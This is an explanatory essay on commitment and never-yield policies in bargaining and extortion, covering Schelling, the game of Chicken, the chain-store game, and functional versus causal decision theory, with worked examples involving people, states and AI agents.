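# Policies of never yielding: when they protect people, states and AI agents, and when they cause escalation

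## What does it mean to commit never to yield?

A never-yield policy is a commitment to refuse every concession under pressure, whatever the consequences in the case at hand. Sometimes this is plain stubbornness, but the economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a bargainer can gain strength by giving up options, writing that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". A commitment here is any act or rule that removes or penalises an agent's later options, so that others can predict what it will do. The agent may be a person, a firm, a government or a computer program.

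One of Schelling's examples is a house sale. The house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer wants to pay only $16,000, but saying so achieves little, because both know he would pay $19,000 rather than lose the house. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $19,000 would now leave him $4,000 worse off than not buying, since he would gain $1,000 on the house and lose $5,000 on the bet. He would also end up worse off at any other price above $16,000, so the seller can either accept $16,000 or keep the house.

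Schelling describes several ways the bet can fail. The seller can find the third party and offer a small sum to cancel it, threatening otherwise to sell at $16,000, which would leave the third party with nothing. The seller may also have already made his own bet that he won't sell below $19,000. If the two bargain by letter and each signs such a bet before the other's letter arrives, there is no sale. And if the seller never learns of the buyer's bet, the buyer has given up his flexibility and gained nothing.

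### Intentions, threats, promises and warnings

A buyer who resolves not to pay more than $16,000 has only an intention. He may be sincere, but he loses nothing by changing his mind, and the seller can infer this. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling made the same point about American pledges to fight for allies. Saying that the United States would fight did not make it true, and even if it was true, saying so did not always make others believe it. Credibility is the degree to which others believe that an agent will carry out a threat or a refusal.

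A threat is a declared intention to harm another party unless it complies, when carrying out the threat would also harm the threatener. Schelling's example is someone who threatens to blow up everyone in the room, himself included, unless you close the window. You will ignore him unless he has somehow left himself no choice but to do it. If a householder tells a trespasser that he will call the police, Schelling calls that a warning, because the householder would want to call them anyway. A warning conveys true information and needs no commitment.

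A promise commits the speaker to do something the other side wants, but people who want to make a binding promise often cannot. A kidnapper who has lost his nerve would like to release his prisoner, and the prisoner would gladly swear never to identify him, but neither can find a way to make that oath binding. Companies solve a milder version of this problem by being open to lawsuits, because few people would lend to a firm that nobody could sue. A threat also needs a promise not to carry it out if the other side complies. "One more step and I shoot" gives a man no reason to stop if he expects to be shot anyway.

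Threats also differ in whether they are meant to prevent an act (deterrence) or to bring one about (which Schelling called compellence). If my car is blocking your road, I can sit still, and you have to decide whether to hit me. To make me move, you have to drive at me so fast that you can no longer stop and only I can avoid the crash. Schelling concluded that a compellent threat needs a deadline, while a deterrent threat can stand indefinitely. He also argued that the compelling side usually has to start the harm to be believed, and must then be able to stop it once the other side complies, and that it has to make clear how much compliance is enough, whereas "stay where you are" is already clear.

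A never-yield policy is simpler than a threat in one respect: it fixes an agent's answer before any demand is made, whereas a threat commits the agent to a reaction that depends on what the other side does. Schelling explained how this can protect the agent. If a would-be threatener knows that its target is already committed to refusing, a threat can't change the target's decision and can only make the damage certain, so a sensible threatener doesn't make one. A threatener that doesn't know about the commitment, or that has also bound itself, goes ahead, and both sides are harmed.

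### The game of Chicken

Game theorists study this situation with a game called Chicken. Two drivers head straight for each other, and each can swerve or keep going. Each wants the other to swerve, and both do worst if neither does. Each cell in the table lists driver A's payoff first and driver B's second.

| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| A goes straight | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

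A best reply is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given the other player's choice. A's best reply is to go straight if B swerves, for +1 instead of 0, and to swerve if B goes straight, for −1 instead of −10. An equilibrium is a pair of choices that are best replies to each other, so neither player gains by changing alone. Chicken has two equilibria in which neither driver chooses at random. In one, A goes straight and B swerves, and in the other they do the reverse. Each driver prefers the equilibrium in which the other swerves. In a third equilibrium, each driver independently chooses at random, going straight with a probability of one in ten. They then crash on average once in a hundred meetings, and each has an average payoff of −0.1.

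The one-in-ten figure is also the point at which a refusal starts to work. Let p be the chance that B goes straight. A's average payoff is −p from swerving and (1 − p) − 10p, or 1 − 11p, from going straight, so swerving is better once p is above 0.1. B therefore only has to convince A that there is a more than 10% chance he will go straight. If the crash payoff were −100 instead of −10, just over 1% would be enough. This is part of the appeal of what Schelling called the threat that leaves something to chance. In *Military Threats*, the political scientist Slantchev sets two similar conditions for threats between states to work. The opponent has to think violence likely enough, and has to find fighting bad enough compared with the concession demanded. In the driving game, though, a worse crash is worse for both drivers, which makes it harder to believe that either would go straight.

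Now suppose A tears out his steering wheel where B can see it. A can only go straight, so B's best reply is to swerve, and A gets +1. If both tear out their wheels, both get −10.

Most real commitments are weaker than a missing steering wheel. They penalize yielding, as the house buyer's bet did, but leave it possible. Suppose A must pay a fine F whenever he swerves. If B is certain to go straight, A gets −1 − F by swerving and −10 by going straight, so he will refuse to swerve only if the fine is larger than 9. With a fine of 5, he would still swerve and end up with −6. But when he is unsure what B will do, the same fine makes him go straight as long as he puts the chance that B goes straight below 60%, compared with 10% without the fine. A moderate penalty can therefore make an agent more reckless even though it would still yield to an opponent who was certain not to.

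The disagreement outcome is what each side gets if they reach no settlement. In the house sale it is no sale, and in Chicken it is the crash. Bargains depend heavily on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry describes a house buyer whose furniture is about to arrive by boat and who has nowhere else to put it. He will pay more if the seller knows this. A party that never yields gets the disagreement outcome whenever the other side also holds firm, so the policy does that party little harm if the outcome is mild and a great deal if it resembles the bottom right-hand cell of the table.

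### Ways of becoming bound

The ideal commitment is visible to everyone and impossible to undo. Armies have sometimes used terrain to make one. Schelling cites the Greek commander Xenophon, who placed his troops with their backs to an impassable ravine so that the enemy could see they had no way to retreat. Other methods are either harder to see or easier to undo.

The parties to a contract can make it as visible as they like by showing the document. A contract is also fairly easy to reverse, because whoever is entitled to the penalty can waive it, as with the house buyer's bet. Schelling's remedy is to bet with so many people that buying them all off becomes too expensive. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) adds economists' standard complaints that contracts leave out contingencies and cost money to enforce.

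Delegation means sending someone who lacks the authority to concede. Suppose a board tells its buying agent to pay no more than $16,000 and cannot meet again for months. The agent is in a strong position if the seller can verify both facts, but the commitment lasts only until someone can reach the board. Other delegates have their own reasons to be tough. Schelling gives the example of car insurers, which can threaten lawsuits more convincingly than their customers can because they have later claims to consider.

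A public pledge binds people because others can see whether they keep it. Union leaders who tell their members that $2 an hour is within reach, and that only incompetents would settle for much less, can hardly accept $1.60. The pledge has no force if the talks and their outcome stay secret. Negotiators can go back on a pledge, but doing so is embarrassing, and they usually get out of it by reinterpreting it. Schelling advises helping an opponent reinterpret his own pledge so that he can concede.

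Reputation works more slowly. A union that bargains with many employers can truthfully say that conceding to one would weaken its position with all the others, a claim that an employer with one plant and one union cannot make. Outsiders can see a reputation only if they can observe past conduct, and Schlegel and Sun note that reputation also requires patient players. A single visible retreat may undo it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that an AI agent's track record also depends on a persistent identity, and that an agent able to return under a new name has no reputation to lose.

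Anger, pride and a desire for revenge can also hold people to a commitment, since an enraged person may accept losses that a calm one would not. Schelling observes that a man who threatens to stab himself on your porch unless you give him $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. Other people can easily see signs of emotion but have trouble telling whether it is real. People can't switch off a real passion at will, though it may fade, and they can't readily acquire one when it would be useful. Schelling thought that making threats convincing did not justify a responsible government becoming fanatical.

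Computer code comes closest to Xenophon's ravine. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) addresses the problem that instructions and agreements are text, and text cannot make an AI agent comply. Legal penalties are a poor substitute, because an agent has no inherent reason to mind them. In the paper's design, the agent can reach the outside world only through a program called the Airlock, which lets an action through only if the agent supplies a machine-checkable proof that the action respects the contract. In the worked example, a travel agency's agent cannot commit more than 2,000 euros of a family's travel budget, however it reasons and even if someone has tampered with it. Both sides can check which software is running before they sign. Such a spending limit would bind a buyer as the house buyer's bet does, but with no third party for the seller to bribe.

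The parties still have to trust the Airlock's software and its description of what each tool does. Schlegel and Sun warn that under less careful arrangements, the owner may alter the code after the other side has inspected it. Code that does bind its owner will also enforce a commitment made by mistake. Ciliberto and colleagues limit that danger with an expiry date (30 days in the travel contract, followed by a refund). *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends cancellation periods for large deals but concedes that these undo an agreement only at human speed.

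### Deciding each case, or keeping to a policy

All these devices counter the temptation to give in once a threat has failed or a refusal has met an opponent who won't move. Keeping one's word then brings only loss, so an agent that decides each case on its merits will give in. In Chicken, it swerves because −1 is better than −10. An agent with a policy chooses beforehand the rule that would serve it best over all the cases it may meet, then follows that rule even when doing so hurts. Some philosophers think a rational agent would do this without any outside device. Functional decision theory is the best-known version of this view.

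Suppose a driver plays chicken against 100 others, scoring +1 for a win, −1 for swerving and −10 for a crash. Five of the others never swerve, and 95 swerve for anyone they know to be immovable. If he decides case by case and the others don't know this, he can swerve for the 5, beat the 95 and finish on +90. But once they learn that he swerves for anyone committed to going straight, they all have a reason to make that commitment first, and he finishes on −100. A known policy of never yielding gives him 95 wins and 5 crashes, for +45. With 19 immovable opponents instead of 5, the same policy scores −109, which is worse than giving way to everybody. These totals also optimistically assume that he can drive again after every crash.

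### Missed deals, standoffs and escalation

The single −10 in the table covers failures that are quite different in practice. In the house example, suppose the seller would accept anything above $15,000. If both sides commit to incompatible prices and walk away, together they miss out on the $5,000 that a sale would have created, but neither is poorer than before they met.

If they do not walk away, and each spends $100 a week on lawyers while waiting for the other to give in, they are in a long standoff. After 25 weeks, they have together spent the whole $5,000. The loss grows steadily, and either can stop it any day by giving in.

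Escalation is a rise in the harm or risk that the parties impose on each other as each responds to the other's last move. It can level off. In runaway escalation, each response does more harm than the last, and the harm grows until something outside the exchange stops it. In a dispute over $5,000, if the buyer does $100 of damage to the seller, the seller responds with $200, and they keep doubling, the tenth response does $51,200 of damage and brings the total to $102,300.

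Refusing concessions leads by itself only to missed deals and standoffs. A conflict escalates out of control only if one side responds to a refusal by raising the pressure and the other hits back harder. Many people who admire firmness think of refusal and retaliation together, but an agent can refuse concessions without retaliating.

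## When does it pay to refuse every threat?

An agent that refuses to make concessions but doesn't retaliate still suffers any harm the threatener inflicts. Its policy is worthwhile only if it prevents enough threats to make up for the harm from those that are still made. This trade-off is easiest to calculate when only the target has committed itself and each threatener is free to decide whether a threat is worth making.

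### How rare do threats have to become?

Let D be what the target loses by meeting a demand, and H what it loses if it refuses and the threat is carried out. H is larger than D, since otherwise the target would have no reason to give in. A target known to yield receives a threat with probability p and loses pD on average. A target known to refuse receives one with probability q and loses qH on average, if threateners always carry out their threats. The target therefore loses less by refusing when q is below pD/H.

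Suppose each threatener demands $100 and threatens $1,000 of harm, and a person who always yields receives a threat in half of all years. Yielding then costs $50 a year on average. If threateners carry out every refused threat, refusing costs less only when the refuser's yearly chance of a threat is below 5%. The policy therefore has to cut the number of threats by a factor of ten to break even, because the harm is ten times the demand. If threateners carry out only half of refused threats, the break-even chance rises to 10%.

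Refusing threats doesn't guarantee receiving fewer of them. If threateners can't tell refusers from yielders, they threaten both equally often, and a refuser loses $500 a year while a yielder loses $50. Refusing may spare other people some threats by making extortion slightly less profitable, but the refuser bears the cost.

Now suppose the threatener predicts each target's policy and threatens only the targets it expects to yield. Its prediction is right with probability a, whichever policy the target has. A yielder receives a threat with probability a, so its expected loss is aD. A refuser receives one only when the prediction is wrong, so its expected loss is (1 − a)H. Refusing has the lower expected loss when (1 − a)H < aD, or equivalently when a > H/(H + D). With D = $100 and H = $1,000 as before, the threatener's predictions must be right more than 1,000/1,100, or about 91%, of the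 time.

| Accuracy of prediction | Yielder's average loss | Refuser's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $50 | $500 |
| 80% | $80 | $200 |
| 91% | $91 | $90 |
| 95% | $95 | $50 |
| 99% | $99 | $10 |

How accurate the threatener's predictions must be depends on how the harm compares with the demand. If the harm is only $200, 67% accuracy is enough. If it is $100,000, the threatener has to be right 99.9% of the time. A worse harm counts against refusing because the target suffers it whenever the threatener predicts wrongly. In Chicken, by contrast, a worse crash meant that a smaller chance of refusal would persuade the other driver to swerve.

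A threatener who mistakenly spares a yielder saves him $100, but one who mistakenly threatens a refuser costs her $1,000, a difference the table doesn't show. So a refuser should worry mostly about how often threateners mistake her for someone who will pay. If they threaten every yielder, refusing costs her less on average than yielding as long as they make that mistake less than 10% of the time (D/H).

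### The chain-store game

A target can become predictable by letting later threateners see how it responded to earlier ones. Economists study this with the chain-store game, which Reinhard Selten published in 1978. A chain has shops in many towns, and in each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If the rival enters, the chain can give way or fight by cutting its prices to ruinous levels. The payoffs below fit the version in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982).

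| What happens in one town | Rival's payoff | Chain's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Rival stays out | 0 | 2 |
| Rival enters, chain gives way | 0.5 | 0 |
| Rival enters, chain fights | −0.5 | −1 |

Entry stands for a threat, and fighting stands for a refusal that hurts the refuser. Selten showed that if everyone is rational and knows the payoffs, the chain can't gain by fighting the first few rivals to frighten off the rest. In the last town there is nobody left to frighten, so the chain gives way and the last rival enters. The rival before him can work out that a fight in his town wouldn't change this, so the chain has no reason to fight him either, and he enters too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so the chain gives way everywhere and earns nothing. Selten called this a paradox because he didn't believe that real rivals would keep entering after watching the chain fight.

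Kreps and Wilson, like Milgrom and Roberts in a companion article in the same issue, changed one assumption so that rivals think there is a small chance the chain enjoys fighting. Suppose there are 20 towns and rivals put that chance at 10%. An ordinary chain, which dislikes fighting, now has a reputation to protect, because if it gives way once, every later rival will know it dislikes fighting and enter. With five or more towns left, including the current one, it would therefore certainly fight, so rivals stay out. With four left, it would fight about 78% of the time. Including the chance that the chain enjoys fighting, the rival faces an 80% risk of a price war and an average payoff of −0.3 from entering, so the rival still stays out. With three left, the overall risk falls to 40%, the average payoff from entering rises to +0.1, and the rival enters.

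So the first 17 rivals stay out, and the ordinary chain earns 34 without fighting any of them. Even if the rivals put the chance at 1% instead of 10%, the first 14 of the 20 still stay out.

This is probably the best argument for refusal that needs no unusual theory of rationality. It requires a long run of later threateners who see what happened earlier and who would be worse off fighting than staying away. It also requires the chain's true character to stay hidden, a condition that *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* (Dilmé and Kolb, 2025) relaxes. In the paper's model, rivals receive new public evidence about the chain's character after every town, whatever the chain does there. A longer run of towns makes a reputation more valuable, but it also gives rivals more evidence of what the chain is really like. A small suspicion of toughness still deters everyone in the early towns of a long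 enough run, provided that fighting costs no more than a certain threshold. Above the threshold, a chain that starts with a weak enough reputation faces entry in the first town, however many towns lie ahead. An agent that only pretends to be immovable can apparently keep it up for a long time if refusing does it little harm, but perhaps not if the harm is large.

### Refusing without a reputation or a binding device

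An agent has no reputational reason to refuse a threat that nobody else will hear about and that will never be repeated. Some decision theorists think it may still have a reason to refuse, based on how the threatener chose its target.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), the standard view among philosophers, an agent picks the act with the best expected effects. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), it picks the act it would be happiest to learn it had chosen. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposed a rival to both. An agent that follows functional decision theory (FDT) treats its choice as the output of a decision procedure. It picks the output that would lead to the best result, given that other people may have modelled the same procedure to predict its choice.

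Their test case is a blackmailer with a secret that incriminates both herself and her victim. She has written a program that, once started, will publish the secret unless the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She predicts perfectly whether the victim would pay on receiving her letter, and she starts the program only if she predicts payment.

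A CDT agent who opens the letter reasons that the program is already running, so it pays $1,000 to avoid losing $1,000,000. An EDT agent does the same. The blackmailer wrote because she predicted the payment. An FDT agent compares what happens if its decision procedure outputs "pay" or "refuse" when a letter comes. If the output is "pay", the blackmailer has predicted this and started the program, and the agent loses $1,000. If the output is "refuse", she has predicted that too and sends no letter, so the agent loses nothing. The agent therefore refuses, and the blackmailer, who can follow the same reasoning, leaves it alone.

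The conclusion doesn't need a perfect predictor. If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of refusers, refusing costs $900 on average, which is still less than $1,000. The FDT agent therefore refuses even with the letter in its hand, knowing that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that the secret will now come out. At an error rate of 0.11%, refusing would cost $1,100 on average, and the same agent would pay. (Yudkowsky and Soares print 0.011%, which must be a slip, since the break-even rate is $1,000/$1,000,000, or 0.1%.)

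Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, had earlier arrived at refusal through what they call policy selection. A policy lists what the agent would do after each possible observation. The agent picks the best policy as though it had observed nothing yet, then does what that policy lists for its actual observation. Decision theorists call such an agent updateless because it doesn't revise its choice of policy when it learns more. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) adds that every decision theory that does revise this choice has an updateless version, so there can be an updateless CDT and an updateless EDT.

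In Soares and Fallenstein's example, a researcher has the source code of an AI system that trades shares, and can predict its behaviour perfectly. He writes a virus that, once released, will cost him and the system at least $150 million each unless the system pays $100 million within a day. He will release it only if he is confident of payment. He therefore releases it if the system's policy is to pay once the virus is out, which loses the system $100 million, but never if its policy is to refuse. An updateless system chooses to refuse, and sticks to that policy even if the virus appears. If the researcher's predictions were imperfect but equally reliable for payers and refusers, refusing would still be the better policy as long as he was right more than 60% of the time, compared with about 99.9% in the $1,000 case.

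### What a causal decision theorist can do in advance

CDT recommends paying once the threat has arrived. But Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a CDT agent would spend money on a binding promise to refuse if someone offered it one early enough, because the promise would cause the blackmailer to predict refusal. An agent that can bind itself cheaply and in time therefore behaves the same way under CDT as under FDT.

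The two kinds of system choose differently when they can commit to refusing only after the researcher has copied their code. In a variant by Soares and Fallenstein, the researcher copies the system's original code, and the system then gets a chance to rewrite itself so that it can't pay. The researcher then decides whether to release the virus, using the old copy to predict whether the system will pay. A CDT system reasons that nothing it does now can affect what that copy implies. If the copy implies that it will pay, the researcher will release the virus anyway, and a system that can't pay will lose $150 million instead of $100 million. The CDT system therefore turns the rewrite down, and Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it might even pay $49 million to avoid it. A system that treats the copy's reasoning and its own as the same calculation accepts the rewrite and expects the researcher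 to have foreseen this.

| How the system decides | Researcher copies the code after the chance to bind | Researcher copies the code before the chance to bind |
|---|---|---|
| CDT with no way to bind itself | Pays $100 million | Pays $100 million |
| CDT with a way to bind itself | No threat | Pays $100 million |
| Updateless CDT | No threat | Pays $100 million |
| FDT, or updateless reasoning that counts the copy's choice as its own | No threat | No threat |

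People disagree about how often the right-hand column matters. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni (2023) argues that the theories diverge in fewer everyday cases than FDT's supporters think. For example, a job candidate who resolves to be bold and then makes a good impression has caused that impression. DiGiovanni also sees no reason to expect FDT agents to end up richer, since CDT agents can also commit to resisting exploitation.

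In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz suggests that an agent with different desires could refuse threats without a new theory of choice. Schwarz had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and recommended major revisions. A proud man who would rather ruin his blackmailer than submit to her will refuse on ordinary causal grounds. If she demands $100 and threatens $1,000 of harm, his pride has to be worth more than $900 to him. If she knows that it is, she gains nothing by threatening him. Schelling made the same point about anger. Unlike functional decision theory, this approach doesn't require anyone to work out what a copy of their own reasoning would have done.

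EDT can lead an agent to pay even when there is no threat. Soares and Fallenstein describe a trading system that assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether the scandal is real and predicts how the system would respond to a letter asking for $100 million. He sends the letter only if there is no scandal and the system will pay, or if there is a scandal and it won't. Paying can't prevent a scandal, but an EDT system that receives the letter pays because paying would prove that there isn't one. On these figures, a system that pays loses about $100.2 million on average, and one that refuses loses $0.6 million. CDT and FDT both refuse.

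### "Never give in to threats"

FDT has no rule that one should never give in to threats, although people often credit it with one. In the blackmail case, a change in the error rate from 0.09% to 0.11% is enough to make an FDT agent pay. A commenter on *Iran and FDT*, an online essay about refusal as a national policy, also objected to attributing this rule to FDT. On the commenter's reading, FDT supports refusal only against someone who can simulate the target well and whose behaviour depends on the simulation, and such threateners are very rare.

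Even a fairly accurate prediction may not give an FDT agent a reason to refuse. The philosopher William MacAskill notes in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that a predictor might go by someone's nationality or past conduct without modelling their reasoning. The prediction then doesn't depend on the output of the target's decision procedure in the way FDT requires. On the most natural reading, he argues, an FDT agent should treat it as a statistical correlation and act as a CDT agent would, so an FDT accountant would pay a blackmailer who had only noticed that accountants usually pay. MacAskill adds that there is no sharp line between noticing a pattern and modelling someone's reasoning, so FDT's recommendation could change because of a trivial difference in how the blackmailer made the prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves list working out what depends on a decision procedure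 as an open problem.

Critics also reject FDT's recommendations in cases where the predictor is almost never wrong. In Schwarz's example, a blackmailer demands a single payment of $1 to keep a secret that would ruin you. She is extremely good, though not perfect, at predicting whether you will pay, and you are certain that nothing like this will ever happen again. He thinks it would be insane not to pay, because you are already being blackmailed and nothing you do now can change that. In MacAskill's version, you must take one of two open boxes. The left box holds a bomb that will burn you to death, and taking the right one costs $100. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion times put the bomb there because she expected you to take the right box. Under FDT, you should take the left box, since an agent disposed to do so would almost never find a bomb in it.

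Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that an agent earns the money because of its disposition, and that predictors will treat an agent differently from the start if it would make an exception on seeing the bomb or the letter. As Schwarz admits, neither side can prove its case from premises the other accepts. But they disagree mostly about what to call rational at the moment of choice. Schwarz agrees that it makes sense to ask which decision rule an engineer should build into an agent that will deal with predictors, and that such an agent might well do better by refusing threats. For someone choosing a policy in advance, the break-even calculations matter more than which theory is called rational.

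Those sums also depend on the threatener caring only about what the target will do. Yudkowsky and Soares restrict their claim to "fair" problems, where outcomes depend on an agent's behaviour and not on the decision theory that produces it. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* describes an extreme exception, a powerful being that destroys any agent it catches using a particular decision theory. A more ordinary exception would be someone who hates those who refuse threats and hunts them down. A reputation for refusing would then put the target in danger.

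### Threateners who predict badly

Most threateners can't predict a target's response by running a copy of its source code. *Iran and FDT* points out that a government facing a stubborn opponent may be a succession of administrations with different aims and little expertise. Each can persuade itself that the opponent will yield this time, so some of the deterrent value of past stubbornness disappears every four to eight years. In the $100 and $1,000 example, if the threatener predicts the target's response correctly 80% of the time, a refuser loses $200 on average and a yielder loses $80.

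A defender of refusal can reply that targets partly control how accurately threateners predict them. Someone whose policy is public, simple and free of exceptions is easier to predict than someone who refuses only when she feels strong. If a target can raise threateners' accuracy from 80% to 95%, her average loss from refusing falls from $200 to $50, and refusing becomes cheaper than yielding. She can also reduce the harm, H, without convincing anyone of anything. For example, an office with good backups loses less if someone carries out a threat to wipe its files. Cutting H from $1,000 to $200 lowers the required accuracy from 91% to 67%.

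These measures don't help against an inattentive threatener. If threateners' accuracy stays at 80% and the harm stays at $1,000, the right policy is to pay, and an FDT agent would pay.

### Threateners who have bound themselves

So far, the threatener has responded to the target's policy, while the target has ignored the threatener's. DiGiovanni questions this asymmetry. The target ignores the threatener's policy because an agent that takes it into account can be exploited. But the threatener can reason the same way, commit to making and carrying out the threat whatever the target's policy is, and expect many targets to give in.

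Yielding can become the cheaper policy if even a few threateners have bound themselves to threaten everyone and always follow through. Suppose the rest predict with 99% accuracy who will yield, and threaten only those people. Against them, a refuser loses $10 on average and a yielder loses $99. Against the bound threateners, a refuser loses $1,000 and a yielder loses $100. Yielding is cheaper overall once more than about 9% of threateners are bound.

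The usual reply is that nobody threatens a rock, so an agent that is just as unresponsive should be just as safe. This is partly right, because carrying out threats against targets who never yield is expensive. If carrying out a threat costs the threatener K and the amount demanded is D, threatening everybody is profitable only when the share of targets who yield is above K/(K + D). If K is $1,000, as high as the target's own loss, that share is 91%. If a fifth of the targets refuse, a threatener committed to threatening everybody and carrying out every refused threat loses $120 per target on average, and would not have made that commitment if he had foreseen the loss.

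But refusing every threat deters a threatener only if he expects the refusal. If he expects few targets to refuse, he will commit himself to carrying out his threats, and if targets expect many threateners to be committed, they will yield, as he expected. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers the extreme case of two agents that can read each other's code and simulate each other perfectly. The threatener might foresee a refusal and give up, but it seems just as plausible that the target foresees a threatener committed to following through, and gives in. Perfect prediction doesn't determine which of them yields, and each has a reason to commit before it learns what the other has done, which is known as a commitment race.

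Being updateless doesn't settle the question either, because, as DiGiovanni argues, two updateless agents who each ignore the other's demand are again playing Chicken with simultaneous moves, and nothing ensures that their guesses about each other are compatible. He still expects capable agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, since extreme demands are risky for whoever makes them. Refusal keeps its advantage when threateners are known to choose their targets, but the target has to find out whether they do.

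### Targets who cannot make a fight costly

In both of the blackmail cases above, the threatener loses as much as the victim if the threat is carried out. This matters because a threatener who loses almost nothing can profit even if most victims refuse. A gang that demands $100 from each shopkeeper, and would spend $10 on petrol to burn down the shop of anyone who refused, makes money as long as more than about 9% of shopkeepers pay. It therefore has little reason to find out which ones would refuse. The chain-store game likewise assumes that a rival loses money in a price war. If he earned even a small profit, he would enter whether or not the chain was going to fight, so the chain would gain nothing from a reputation for fighting.

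If a gang were certain that a shopkeeper would never pay, and had no other business in the street, it would not spend even $10 on petrol to burn her shop. But gangs usually collect from other shops too. If there are 20, burning one may persuade the other 19 to pay. The gang is then in the position of Selten's chain, and the shopkeeper is in that of a local rival. A reputation benefits whichever side has more encounters still to come. A lone shopkeeper has only one shop to lose, and her policy of never paying may mainly give the gang a chance to show the others what happens if they refuse.

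A shopkeeper who refuses a gang's threats does better if the other shops refuse too, because burning one shop then won't scare the rest into giving in. Anything that makes arson riskier for the gang, such as cameras or a police force that investigates, also helps by giving the gang less reason to carry out its threat. Without such help, refusing may still be admirable, but it is unlikely to leave her better off.

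### Extortion and ordinary bargaining

The last objection is that many demands that look like blackmail come from people with a real stake in the outcome. *Iran and FDT* argues that a country's adversaries often care about its weapons or allies for their own sake, and would act against the country even with no hope of a concession. Refusing their demands doesn't remove their reason to act, and a compromise may leave both sides better off than a fight.

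For example, suppose your neighbour plans an extension that is worth $300 to him and would do $1,000 of damage to your garden and your view. He offers to drop it for $500. If you have a policy of never paying, he will build even if he knows about it, because he wants the extension anyway. You lose $1,000 instead of $500, and he gains $300 instead of $500. Now suppose that the extension is worthless to him and would cost him $200 to build, so he would start only if he expected you to pay him to stop. If he knows you never pay, he won't build, and you keep your money.

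A useful test is what the other party would do if it knew you could not respond. The neighbour who wants the space would build anyway, so he is proposing a trade, while the one who wants only your money would not build and is therefore making a threat. An FDT agent makes the same distinction without a separate rule, because its refusal changes what the second neighbour does but not what the first does.

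Many demands combine compensation for a real loss with an attempt to take most of the gain from a deal. If the neighbour who values his extension at $300 asks for $900 not to build it, the first $300 compensates him for giving it up. The other $600 would give him most of the $700 that the two of you gain when he doesn't build. You can refuse to pay $900 and offer $400, which would leave him better off than building. This is ordinary hard bargaining, in which both sides want a deal. If you follow a rule against paying under any pressure, the two of you lose the whole $700 because you wanted to avoid an unfair split.

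The test also depends on knowing whether the neighbour really wants a bigger kitchen, and he has a strong incentive to say he does. If you pay $500 to everyone who says this, you will attract people who don't want one. Refusing everyone keeps these pretenders away, but the genuine builders will go ahead, and each will cost you $1,000. With these figures, refusing everyone is better only if paying would attract more pretenders than there are genuine builders.

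## What happens when both sides refuse to yield?

A driver who tears out his steering wheel does well if the other driver can still swerve. Whether the tactic is worth the risk depends on how many other drivers have done the same. Suppose a large population of drivers meet in random pairs and play Chicken with the payoffs used earlier (+1 for winning, −1 for giving way and −10 each for a crash). A share x of them are visibly bound to go straight. The others swerve whenever they meet a bound driver. When two unbound drivers meet, they toss a coin to decide who swerves, so each gets 0 on average.

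An unbound driver then averages −x, and a bound driver averages 1 − 11x. These are the same expected payoffs as in a single game against someone who goes straight with probability x.

| Share of drivers who are bound | Bound driver's average | Unbound driver's average |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | +1.00 | 0.00 |
| 5% | +0.45 | −0.05 |
| 10% | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| 20% | −1.20 | −0.20 |

Drivers who remove their steering wheels do better than the others only while they make up fewer than 10% of all drivers. If drivers copy whatever seems to be working, the share will rise to about 10% and stay there, with everyone averaging −0.1, compared with 0 if no one could remove the wheel. The drivers without wheels win most of their meetings, but they lose slightly more in crashes than they gain from those wins.

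Oddly, a worse crash makes the problem smaller. If each driver lost 100 in a crash instead of 10, committing never to yield would stop being worthwhile once 1% of drivers had done it, and everyone's average payoff would be −0.01. But this assumes people know roughly how many others are committed before they decide, which is harder to learn when only one meeting in 10,000 ends in a crash.

### Commitments that may not hold

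Now suppose that commitments can fail. Two drivers each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to attempt a commitment that holds with probability s. If only one tries, he averages +s and the other −s. If both try, the cases where only one commitment holds cancel out on average, but with probability s² both hold and the drivers crash, so each averages −10s².

If the other driver isn't trying, a driver who tries averages +s instead of 0. If the other driver is trying, he averages −10s² instead of −s, which is better as long as s is below 10%. So below 10%, each driver gains by trying whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if neither had tried. At s = 5%, each averages −0.025 instead of 0. Neither can avoid this loss by holding back alone, because he would then average −0.05.

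When s is above 10%, a driver facing someone who is sure to try does better by not trying, so the decision to try is itself a game of Chicken. With s = 50%, two drivers who both try average −2.5. If each instead randomises so that the other does equally well by trying or not trying, each tries one time in five, is bound one time in ten, and averages −0.1, as in the population above.

Vincent Crawford published the first formal model of this problem in 1982. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) presents a simpler version. Two people simultaneously demand shares of $100. If the demands add up to more than $100, each person privately learns what backing down would cost him. With probability q, it would cost more than the whole $100, so he is stuck with his demand. Otherwise, it would cost nothing. Both then simultaneously choose whether to stand firm or accept the other's offer.

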